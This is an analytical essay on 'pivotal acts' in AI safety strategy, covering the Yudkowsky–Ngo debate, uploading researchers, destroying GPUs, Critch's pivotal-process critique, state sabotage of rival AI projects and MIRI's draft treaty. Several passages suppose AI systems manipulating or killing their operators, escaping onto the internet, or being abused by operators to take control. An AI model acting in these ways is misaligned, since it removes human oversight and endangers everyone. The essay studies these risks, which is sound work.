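Arbital's examples of achievements that would not count as pivotal include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI has since helped with the last of these. As Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced on November 20, 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it. AI development continued as before, as the card comparison would predict. The proof doesn't show anyone how to stop a careless project or align a superintelligence.

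The comparison leaves out what people do with their time. Slower dealing helps if somebody is meanwhile turning black aces red. A 1% slowdown over twenty years gains only about ten weeks, but a delay of several years could matter a great deal. Small improvements can also add up, since eighty cards that each raised the red share by one percentage point would do as much as the single pivotal one. Some critics of the term "pivotal act" think that complicated systems usually become safe through many overlapping precautions, and that searching for one decisive act distracts people from them. This is a fair point, but anyone who relies on small steps still has to explain how those steps would together end the acute risk period.

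### Ranking the candidates by the thinking they need

Among acts that are big enough, Yudkowsky's minimality principle favors the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if it looks more physically drastic. To apply the principle, a project needs some idea of which kinds of thinking are most dangerous. Yudkowsky gave a rough ranking in September 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, who worked on plans for governing AI.

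Ngo proposed that the AI's pivotal act could be to make faster progress on alignment than people can. In their exchange, Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than having an AI design microscopic machines, although an AI that only writes research looks like the mildest option. An AI that does alignment research has to think in great detail about how to write AI code and about human psychology, and those subjects are closely related to building a more powerful AI and manipulating its operators. He thought designing machines was lethally dangerous too, but somewhat less so. He expected the first alignment method that works in practice to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from subjects it doesn't need.

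The best-known example of a pivotal act from MIRI's Yudkowsky, ordering an AI to melt all the GPUs in the world, is a stand-in for a different act that he has kept secret. He chose it because it seemed about as powerful, and about as far outside acceptable politics, as a real pivotal act would have to be. In *AGI Ruin*, he called it a mild overestimate of the power needed. He also thought an AI that could do it would be needlessly hard to align, because it would have to operate out in the world among countless complications. Keeping the real act secret lets him assure anyone shocked by the example that he doesn't plan to do it, but the public can't check whether the real act is easier.

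One candidate on Arbital's list is for a task AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences directly. The AI would have to stop every project that could build one, including hidden projects, while causing only an acceptable amount of damage. Ideally the prevention would be temporary, so that people could still build a good superintelligence later. There would also be little time. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years before too many others had it as well. This candidate looks poor by the minimality principle, because finding hidden projects and anticipating their next moves requires a detailed understanding of people. It looks better if the operators do that part themselves.

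To be pivotal, human intelligence enhancement would have to make the best enhanced people clearly smarter than the smartest people alive now. An expensive treatment that added five IQ points and didn't work reliably on the very intelligent would not count, and Arbital calls a widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of 120 a borderline case. Enhancement might need little dangerous thinking from an AI, or no AI at all. But Steven Byrnes, arguing against Wei Dai's plan in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, objected that more geniuses might speed up dangerous AI as much as safety research. Enhancement is therefore pivotal only if the enhanced people work mainly on making AI safe, or if something holds everyone else back in the meantime. Embryo selection would also take about twenty years to produce adult researchers.

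The list also includes nanotechnology, but only if it gives the operators a direct route to one of the other items. The remaining candidate is uploading, or copying human minds into software. It would speed up alignment research while leaving people to do the thinking that Yudkowsky didn't want to give to an AI.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In Arbital's example, a task AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year they do 500,000 researcher-years of work, which would take a thousand ordinary researchers five centuries. Running faster also helps with problems in which every step depends on the one before, which adding more people doesn't speed up much. Even if a rival project were only a month behind, the uploads would have more than 800 years of working time before it caught up.

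Only the uploads' thinking is faster, though. A week-long laboratory experiment would seem to them to last about 190 years, and a calculation that takes an ordinary computer one minute would seem to take a week. If alignment is mainly a problem of theory, they would have almost as much time as they wanted. But if researchers have to train AIs and watch what they do, the speed would help only by giving the uploads more time to design each experiment extremely well.

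The uploaded researchers might also fail. Arbital acknowledges that uploading them would neither save the world nor destroy it, because they would still have to solve alignment. The act counts as pivotal because it replaces hurried work in a race with work that people have time to check. Without the AI there would be no uploads at all, whereas research on truckers is a small addition to a large pool.

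Before any of this, the AI has to copy the researchers faithfully. In Arbital's example, operators order a behaviorist AI to build a device that scans brains and runs them with as little error as possible. The AI has to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators would then have to decide whether to trust the result. An upload might remember its childhood, do brilliant mathematics and pass every interview, but care a little less than the original about the people outside. A fault in the scanner would probably affect all fifty uploads in the same way, so they might not notice it by comparing themselves with one another.

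Small instabilities could also build up over such long lives. Suppose, for illustration, that each upload has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per subjective year of becoming deranged or hungry for power. Over one subjective century, the chance that all fifty avoid this is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The group could survive the loss of a few members if the others noticed and could overrule them. But the operators outside would have trouble supervising people who live through 27 years every day.

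Uploading could even cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophes include a very detailed brain scan that reveals how the brain's algorithms work, which quickly leads to a misaligned AI based on them. A project that uploads researchers would therefore have to keep its scans and methods secret.

Despite these problems, uploading fits the minimality principle better than the other jobs on the list for a task AI. The AI performs one piece of engineering with a describable result, and people make the judgments about values and AI. Uploading is still an extremely demanding job for an AI that nobody fully trusts.

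### Whether a weak AI could do it

The plan would be far safer if some pivotal act needed only an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no such act exists, because if a weak AI could do the job, people could presumably do it already. They can't, because the projects they want to stop belong to people who are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. The AI therefore has to find something that people were nowhere near finding. It also can't learn the job by practicing safely, since nobody can stage a million rehearsals of stopping every AI project on Earth.

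This argument moves rather quickly from "people can't do it" to "it takes a dangerous AI". People might fail at a job because it has too many steps, for example, rather than because it requires strategic cunning. Ngo thought AIs could understand the world much better than people do while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He argued that evolution shaped people to survive and compete, whereas developers can train an AI mostly to answer questions or solve mathematical problems.

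Yudkowsky doubted that these abilities would stay separate, but he allowed one exception. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, people might be able to build a machine that found the proof by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics deeply. He knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proving a theorem, but he said he would switch to working on one if anyone showed it to him.

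With Claude's help, a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and no disaster followed. So an AI can help people do something they couldn't do unaided without being lethal, at least in mathematics. Yudkowsky hadn't ruled this out. In a later dialogue, he and Ngo both guessed that mathematics requires shallower thinking than science does. But Claude is a general-purpose model, not the narrow proof machine Yudkowsky described, so its success doesn't show that developers can create mathematical ability without creating other abilities too.

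In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that people would be getting correct scientific papers out of shallow systems like GPT-3 within about five years. Current models have gone further than that. He could reply that they are no longer shallow, but that would mean deeper AIs have so far been less lethal than he feared. Either way, AIs can now safely do more than he expected, which leaves more room for a weak pivotal act. Nobody has yet found a way to get from proving theorems to stopping other AI projects, but people have kept looking. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, includes one about mathematical AIs from April 2022 and one proposing a "better version" of the pivotal act from August 2025.

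Several of Ngo's other suggestions would limit the AI's contact with the world. For example, it might analyze data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be safer than doing experiments, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that ability. Developers might also train an AI on short jobs, so that it loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible precaution, but he recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. An AI limited only by its training might therefore exceed that limit tenfold.

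Ngo also imagined an AI that only writes plans, which people then carry out. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the ability needed to find a plan that works. Finding one is hard because the AI has to predict how a complicated world will respond and steer through it, and an AI that can do this is dangerous even if people carry out the plan. He could easily write a program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help Ngo save the world. Ngo hoped that training could get a planning AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing microscopic machines would still be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

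One reader of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky suggested hiding so much about physics and human biology from a narrow task AI that it couldn't model the world well enough to take over. People would use only the solutions they could verify or test. Such checking can be powerful. Programs verified the Riemann proof within a day of its announcement, even though nobody could sensibly read its 17 million lines. But there is no equivalent of Lean for checking a plan to stop rival projects. Even after testing a device in a laboratory, people can't test in advance how every government and company will respond to it.

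Two of Ngo's candidates relied on politics. An AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could cooperate without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Or it might produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that if they would, people could set it up now without an AI. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to have an AI work on.

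This last reply seems hasty. If an AI helped design a demonstration of the danger, and independent experts could repeat it, the demonstration could change leaders' minds without manipulating them. It might not change enough minds, but a stronger AI wouldn't obviously fix that.

Yudkowsky and others have looked for a weak pivotal act for years and haven't found one, which is the strongest support for his claim that none exists. His case that none can exist is weaker, because he admits that the right theorem would refute it and gives only a general reason to expect that nothing else will.

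### Why destroying chips would only restart the race

An act can be powerful enough and still fail because its effects don't last. Wei Dai, commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, objected that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. Wei Dai seems to know which act Yudkowsky really has in mind, and thinks it has similar problems. One reply was that a team should go ahead anyway if it has a real solution to alignment, has done a great deal of checking and has a sound process for governing the result. That may answer doubts about whether to act, but it doesn't explain how the effects would last.

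Destroying the chips would not erase what people know about building AI. In the later dialogue, Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had produced a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every fifteen months. If industry took three years to replace the chips and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a project would need about a fifth as many chips as before. Progress would probably be slower without chips to test ideas on, so this is an upper estimate of the savings. But developers would resume the race with better algorithms than they had when the chips were destroyed.

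Controls on chips become less effective over time for the same reason. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers might keep AGI contained for seven years if they held all the chips for training AI, and if everyone knew exactly where the danger began and wasn't tempted to go past it. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to build at first. At the rate Ngo cited, it would take about 2,300 after seven years, about 50 after fourteen, and little more than one after twenty-one. Governments that began by monitoring a few large data centers would eventually have to monitor individual computers. Yudkowsky worried that a completely new approach to AI could make that necessary sooner.

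For the effects to last, someone has to keep stopping new projects until the danger is over. A task AI could do this, but "stop every dangerous project from now on" has no natural end and requires the AI to keep outwitting people who are trying to evade it. That is much closer to a sovereign's job than painting cars is. The operators could instead give the AI a new, limited order every year, but they would then have to keep control of a very powerful AI for as long as the danger lasted.

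Alternatively, a short delay could be enough if people used it for something that permanently improved the odds. If it took two years to upload researchers and another year for the uploads to do their work, three years without rivals would be enough. Burning the GPUs would then be half of a pivotal act, and uploading would be the other half. Both would have to succeed, so if the delay had an 80% chance of working and the uploads had an 80% chance of succeeding in the time it gained, the combination would have a 64% chance of working.

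## Stopping rivals by force or by agreement

A project that intends to shut down its rivals must first operate alongside them for years. In that time it hires people, loses some to competitors and deals with governments, so its intentions will probably become known. Andrew Critch (2022) argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that having the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it.

### What the intention does before the act

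Critch, an AI risk researcher, wrote about plans to use a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counted as force anything that violates private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. His examples include hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and threatening such attacks unless they stop their projects.

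The trouble starts with hiring, because the project needs people who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which then stop cooperating. As the project grows, its members no longer all know one another, and a new colleague with an unusual opinion starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the project down or defend themselves. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the head of such a lab would have reason to fear the staff, because someone willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might also walk out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the lab.

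Departing employees tell rivals about the plan, and the rivals hurry because they stand to lose all influence over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They then take more risks, which worsens the race that was supposed to justify the plan.

Critch had heard dozens of people defend such plans by arguing that one project's caution can't protect the world from a careless rival. He agreed, but denied that the cautious project must therefore destroy its rivals' hardware itself. A company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities along the way. It can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help regulate everyone. Critch even wanted humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency,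 such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers preparing the means to do it.

Critch supported these predictions about how people would behave with reasoning rather than cases. The nearest real case is MIRI's early plan to build a friendly AI, which Wei Dai blames for drawing others into the race. Steven Byrnes, replying to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, separated that plan from MIRI's public talk about superintelligence. He thought the talk might well have sped up AI, but doubted that the plan had. He guessed that DeepMind's founder expected MIRI to fail at building anything powerful, and so had no reason to race it. If Byrnes is right, a declared plan frightens rivals only when they think the project could succeed. They would probably think so of the two-stage plan, since it requires a project with a commanding lead.

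One commenter on Critch's sequel thought a project's initial attitude hardly mattered, because its AGI would talk the team out of a unilateral act if that were a mistake. This assumes an AGI that understands politics and that the team can trust on political questions. A task AI built to know as little as possible about human minds could not give such advice. The project's attitude would also affect hiring and cause fear before any AGI could advise the team.

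### A pivot without a single actor

Critch still wanted the world to change course, but he proposed that many institutions each carry out part of the change, which he called a "pivotal process". His placeholder example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed this system on everyone, whereas if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it, the change would come gradually and alarm fewer people. Critch granted that this involves very hard coordination problems, and he didn't predict success.

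Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how secure "way more secure" is, who would run the emitters, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, and that a proposal can sound milder simply because it is vague.

Other commenters found problems with the detectors at any sensitivity. Detectors that were too sensitive would shut down ordinary computers, while less sensitive ones would let a rogue AI through. Even accurate detectors would have to be designed perfectly in advance if they were never updated, and an AI could attack any updates. An engineer in the discussion thought careful design could make such a system much harder to hack than most people assume, but pointed out that even without being hacked, it can fail to catch a rogue AI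 that doesn't look suspicious.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that a plan can be "safer" because the project itself is less likely to cause a disaster or because a disaster is less likely overall. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious AGI project that waits for many institutions is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a careless project may cause one in the meantime. Bensinger expected the world to end within a few years of the first AGI unless somebody prevented it, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without that wait. He also worried that flaws would be harder to see in plans with many layers and participants.

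Bensinger estimated that, if anything saves the future, there is about a 2 to 5% chance it will be a process. A commenter who disagreed with him gave almost the same range for deliberately planned pivotal acts. The commenter thought they disagreed because MIRI's side expected sharp jumps in AI ability and the other side expected gradual change. Bensinger rejected this explanation, saying his view came from particular beliefs about general intelligence and not from a preference for discontinuity.

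In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares replied to an imaginary Critch, warning that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He thought the chance for AGI teams to agree not to race had passed in about 2015. Even if they did agree, he argued, they would still need a way to end the danger before outsiders caught up, and leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones. He suggested that anyone who expected governments to coordinate on AI should first try getting them to coordinate on pandemic preparedness, since the world had just had a warning about pandemics. He endorsed attempts to prove him wrong, and called sufficiently good global coordination "a win condition".

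The replies show that Critch had not described a process that would work, though he had hardly claimed to. Whether such a process could arrive in time depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous, and Paul Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up resources that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own.

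Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the politics. He argued that a lab with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. In his view, preferring that route to ordinary influence on policy requires extreme confidence that policy will fail. He agreed that "don't build powerful AI" demands a kind of cooperation that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptations smaller, and COVID-19 had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the occasion. But he gave such a policy a much higher chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all.

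A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A faster takeoff would be less favorable to his position, because institutions would have less time to react to what AIs had demonstrated, and Bensinger's worry about delay would carry more weight.

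### Sabotage before the finish

Rival states could act before a project does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will disable a foreign AI project that seems close to decisive superiority. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state is in danger when a rival nears superintelligence, because everyone may die if the rival loses control of the AI, and the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

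The proposed attacks on a rival's AI project escalate in stages. Spies can start by reading the developer's internal messages. Insiders or hackers can then quietly corrupt training, which is hard to detect because training often goes wrong anyway. The later stages are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centers, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data center would not help much. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project.

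Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their proposal with calls for a pivotal act, but they don't work out how deterrence would affect one. The effect seems large, because a foreign government can't verify that a task AI has only one job, or that its operators will stop at one, and the power needed for the job would alarm that government whatever the job was. So the project would have to finish before other states understood what it was doing, or have so large a lead that they could no longer respond. Several extra years of digging would also use up the entire lead Yudkowsky expected the first groups to have.

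A project that needed few chips could hide more easily. Byrnes expects superintelligence to depend much more on new ideas than on computing power. If he is right, neither saboteurs nor inspectors would have a conspicuous data center to look for.

Deterrence also has weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits it with slowing both sides, since neither gains by rushing toward a project the other will sabotage. But if AI companies became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and relying on that threat to keep the peace would be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. One precedent it cites is American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect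 the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will push states toward inspections, and eventually toward developing superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

### Why secrecy weakens the case for launching

A team could try to escape both the fear and the sabotage by working in secret, but Wei Dai's argument about "illegible" safety problems counts against this. People can easily miss such problems, or can't explain them well enough to convince decision-makers. Even if alignment were in fact easy, a small team could not become confident enough of this to justify launching a world-altering AI. A careful team would therefore never launch one, which would make its project pointless, and a team that did would be reckless.

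Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw and that each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting it. If ten reviewers inside the project find nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is still about 26%. If a hundred find nothing, it is about 0.003%. These figures assume that reviewers miss flaws independently, but real reviewers share blind spots, particularly when one organization has hired and trained them all. Ten insiders finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, and reviews by outsiders with different assumptions add more. But outsiders can check the design only if the project shares it with them, which may also reveal it to rivals.

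Speed has a similar effect. Suppose the outside review takes six months, and each month there is a 3% chance that a careless rival launches a lethal AI. Waiting then carries a risk of about 17%, which is better than launching immediately with a 26% chance that a hidden flaw kills everyone. If the race is closer and the monthly risk is 10%, waiting carries a risk of about 47%, so even a careful team can have good reason to launch immediately.

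Wei Dai's argument was about an AI with an open-ended mandate. It is somewhat weaker against a task AI, because operators can try the AI on smaller jobs first and correct some mistakes. But those jobs don't let them practice the pivotal act itself.

Dai connects his point about public trust to the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal against building superintelligence without "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A secret project can have neither. Byrnes replied that an open, international project would be fairer but probably no safer. Its members would still rely on contested philosophy, overlook hidden problems and end up able to seize great power. If they waited for the world's consent, somebody else would build the AI first. His reply depends on the assumption that nobody could stop these rivals. If governments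 could, the open project would have time for the checking that a secret one lacks.

### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

MIRI reached this conclusion after the research directions it had launched in 2017 made slower progress than it had hoped. In December 2020 it announced that they had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. In comments under Wei Dai's essay, Oliver Habryka described the outcome as a "halt, melt, and catch fire" move.

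In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it expected extinction unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI. This was a considerable change, at least in emphasis, because less than two years earlier Soares had thought international coordination could not be done. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's success had drawn governments' attention to AI, though the new strategy did not imply that a halt had become likely.

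Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to the public in September 2025 in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and the book calls for an international ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, argues against merely preparing to stop AI development later, because the situation may not become any clearer before it is too late.

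MIRI's governance researchers published a more detailed draft agreement that November, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains it article by article. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (the individual calculations that chips perform) would need monitoring and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and any run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. By 2025, about thirty models had already been trained with more than ten times that limit, so the agreement would push AI development back rather than freeze it.

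Owners of more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to move them into monitored buildings. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips running at 40% of their top speed would pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Someone could still link many small clusters, so the draft also restricts research on training across scattered machines.

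It also restricts research on more efficient training, which would otherwise erode these limits just as it erodes controls on chips. At the rate of progress Ngo cited, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁴ after about eight and a half years. MIRI's governance team estimated in a December 2025 post that the computation needed to match results already achieved may be falling sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the same change would take less than fourteen months. Without limits on research, a ban on large training runs might therefore become ineffective almost as soon as countries had ratified it.

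The draft answers most of the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch. The two governments run the system by unanimous vote, and a joint technical body monitors the chips. If a country tries to build a superintelligence anyway, members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, make narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, describes it as a defensive military coalition of the kind that former enemies have formed against a common threat. The arrangement is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many institutions would carry it out openly, and it is also as frightening as Yudkowsky said any honest version would be.

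Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed voluntary pauses because militaries want the abilities a pause would forbid, and because countries will break a treaty backed by neither verification nor force. The text of MIRI's agreement provides for both. A member can leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time the others may make sure that it keeps no capacity to build a superintelligence, which a great power might not accept.

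### What a halt and an AI-performed act each require

A commenter on Critch's first essay suggested that plans can substitute technical ability for political ability, and vice versa. The extremes are someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement, without allies, and someone who already ruled the world and had no need of one. A pivotal act by a task AI depends more on technical ability. A small group can decide on it, but must first align a dangerously capable AI under time pressure, and must get the act right the first time. A halt requires no advance in alignment, but at least two rival governments have to agree to it, inspect each other and keep the agreement going every year.

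Diplomats can try again if negotiations collapse, but a task AI that goes wrong during a pivotal act may kill everyone. This favors trying to negotiate a halt first, even if it seems less likely to work, provided that the attempt doesn't use up time the technical project needs. MIRI's older view was that it would use up that time, because careful projects were the most likely to wait.

A halt has to hold year after year. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. Ten years could be enough if people used them well, and MIRI wants to use them for coordination, more resilient infrastructure and research into designing superhuman minds safely. But ordinary people would have to do that research at ordinary speed, because a halt doesn't produce fifty uploaded researchers.

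A lasting halt would also change the reasons for having two stages, because governments would already have stopped other projects, which was the task AI's main purpose. People might still build a task AI for narrower work, such as developing uploading technology, but a much weaker AI might be enough, and its builders could let outsiders examine it for years before anyone used it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Diplomacy was still at an early stage in late 2026. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and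 Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but that is Trump's name for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses only "AI". Analysts told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the countries share the risk but remain competitors. MIRI has sketched a path in which secure channels between officials come in the second of several steps, before negotiations on limits begin. The new channel could let one government warn the other that a training run had gone wrong, but it gives neither the right to inspect or stop the run.

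## Holding power during the interim

Right after a successful pivotal act, nobody yet knows how to build a safe sovereign. Until somebody does, other AI projects have to stay stopped, and new ones have to be prevented. The operators have to keep control of the task AI and remain able to correct it. Nobody must make an irreversible decision about the long-run future during the interim, because its purpose is to let people make that decision slowly.

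These conditions can fail separately. A hidden project could build a lethal superintelligence, one faction of the operators could use the task AI against everyone else, or an honest majority could launch a sovereign decades too soon.

### How much risk the interim can carry

A toy model shows how safe the interim has to be. Let r be the chance that one of these failures ruins everything in any one year, and let T be the number of years it takes to learn to build a sovereign. If r stays constant, the chance of getting through the interim is (1 − r)^T. Any values given for r are invented.

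| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Survive 10 years | Survive 30 years | Survive 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |

If the research takes 30 years, a 20% yearly risk leaves about a 0.1% chance of survival, while a 0.5% risk leaves about 86%. If a pivotal act cut the yearly risk from 20% to 5%, humanity would still fail to reach the second stage about four times in five, even though the act would look like a great success at the time.

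Once rivals are under control, most of the remaining risk may come from the operators. Suppose the annual risk is 0.2% from rivals and 2% from the operators. The chance of surviving 30 years is then about 51%. Eliminating the risk from rivals would raise it only to 55%, whereas halving the risk from the operators would raise it to 70%.

In a real interim, the risk would vary over time. It might be highest in the first months, while other governments are deciding how to respond, or it might grow as better algorithms make projects easier to hide. Faster research could also shorten the wait, which is why running uploaded researchers at high speed is attractive. At a constant risk of 2% a year, cutting the work from 30 years to 10 raises the chance of survival from 55% to 82%.

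### A temptation that lasts as long as the task AI

Arbital calls moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of a task AI. The builders of a sovereign face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over other people. Once the sovereign is running, it takes no further orders, even from them. The operators of a task AI become the most powerful people in the world and must then keep deciding what to order. Corrigibility doesn't help, since an AI that reliably obeys its operators will also obey them when they abuse their power.

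Even well-meaning operators could give in to the temptation to use their power. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who usually argues against locking in anyone's idea of a good future, admitted that the hypothetical offer they dread most is a button that would end suffering forever but also lock in their own views about what a flourishing life is. Operators would constantly face smaller versions of that offer, because they could order the AI to end a famine, stop a war or remove a dictator. Each of these could be a bounded task, so a task AI's design would not rule it out, but after a hundred such orders the operators would be governing the world.

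The people giving the orders would also change. MIRI made trustworthy command a condition for the project that builds the AI, but over thirty years many of the original operators would retire or die. If the group turned over completely every ten years, and each new group had a 95% chance of being as trustworthy as the last, the chance of three good successions in a row would be about 86%.

### Soares's case for trusting the operators

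Nate Soares of MIRI often hears the objection that a small group should not have so much control over the future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he agrees that such a group must not directly decide how the future goes. He compares locking in today's values to the Romans locking in theirs two thousand years ago. He argues that the operators should first end the danger, then hand the question of how the future goes to a healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. He doesn't specify the process, and he avoids mentioning CEV because many listeners take it for one more political faction. But he rules out an immediate, binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future, because he thinks it would not realistically work.

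Soares feels "pretty good" about humanity's prospects for finding such a process if it survives that long. He points out that science has a good record with problems that looked hard, and that without the threat of AGI people could take as long as they needed. But scientists can usually repeat a failed experiment, while a transfer of power over the whole future may happen only once. It would also have to be carried out by the people who would lose power.

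He also expects the difficulty of alignment to filter out bad operators. He thinks anyone who ends the acute risk period without killing everyone must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to want to give up their power. This is plausible, but the filter may not be very strong. If half of the groups trying to build a task AI would later hand over power, and those groups were three times as likely as the others to succeed at alignment, a quarter of the successful groups would still keep power. The filter would be weaker if alignment were easier than Soares expects, because more of the reckless groups would succeed. It also applies only to the engineers, and a company's owners or a government might take control of the AI once it worked.

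Another reason Soares gives is that most people who locked in their present morals would do badly even by their own standards. He guesses that a sovereign guided by his own extrapolated volition would do much the same as one guided by humanity's, since he cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future. This gives a thoughtful operator a good reason to leave the long run open, but it does much less to protect people alive during the interim, because an operator could preserve every option for the distant future and still spend thirty years rewarding friends and punishing enemies.

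Soares is also reassured by the researchers he knows. They treat equality, moral humility and concern for future minds as given, and they often say that it shouldn't matter who does the work if it is done properly. He argues that a cynic would not have predicted this. These attitudes are some evidence about the researchers' values, but it is easy to renounce power before having it, and the eventual operators may be a different group.

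No procedure for handing the decision to others is completely neutral, either. Someone has to choose who counts as a participant, how to settle disagreements and how much the participants may change their minds during the process. The operators can still pursue a more modest version of Soares's aim, which is to give their own values no more weight than anyone else's.

His argument explains why good operators would want to give up their power, but nothing in it would make bad ones do so. Rules about who can give orders might help. Suppose there are seven operators, each with an independent 10% chance of being willing to abuse the AI. If any one of them can give it orders, there is a 52% chance that at least one person who can is willing to abuse it. If an order needs five of the seven, the chance that enough of them are willing falls to about one in 5,600. A stop command could still need only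 one person. Operators who chose one another would tend to share the same faults, so the real benefit would be smaller. The AI would also have to enforce the rule against its own operators, so alignment would have to cover the rule too.

### Seizures of power and failures of judgment

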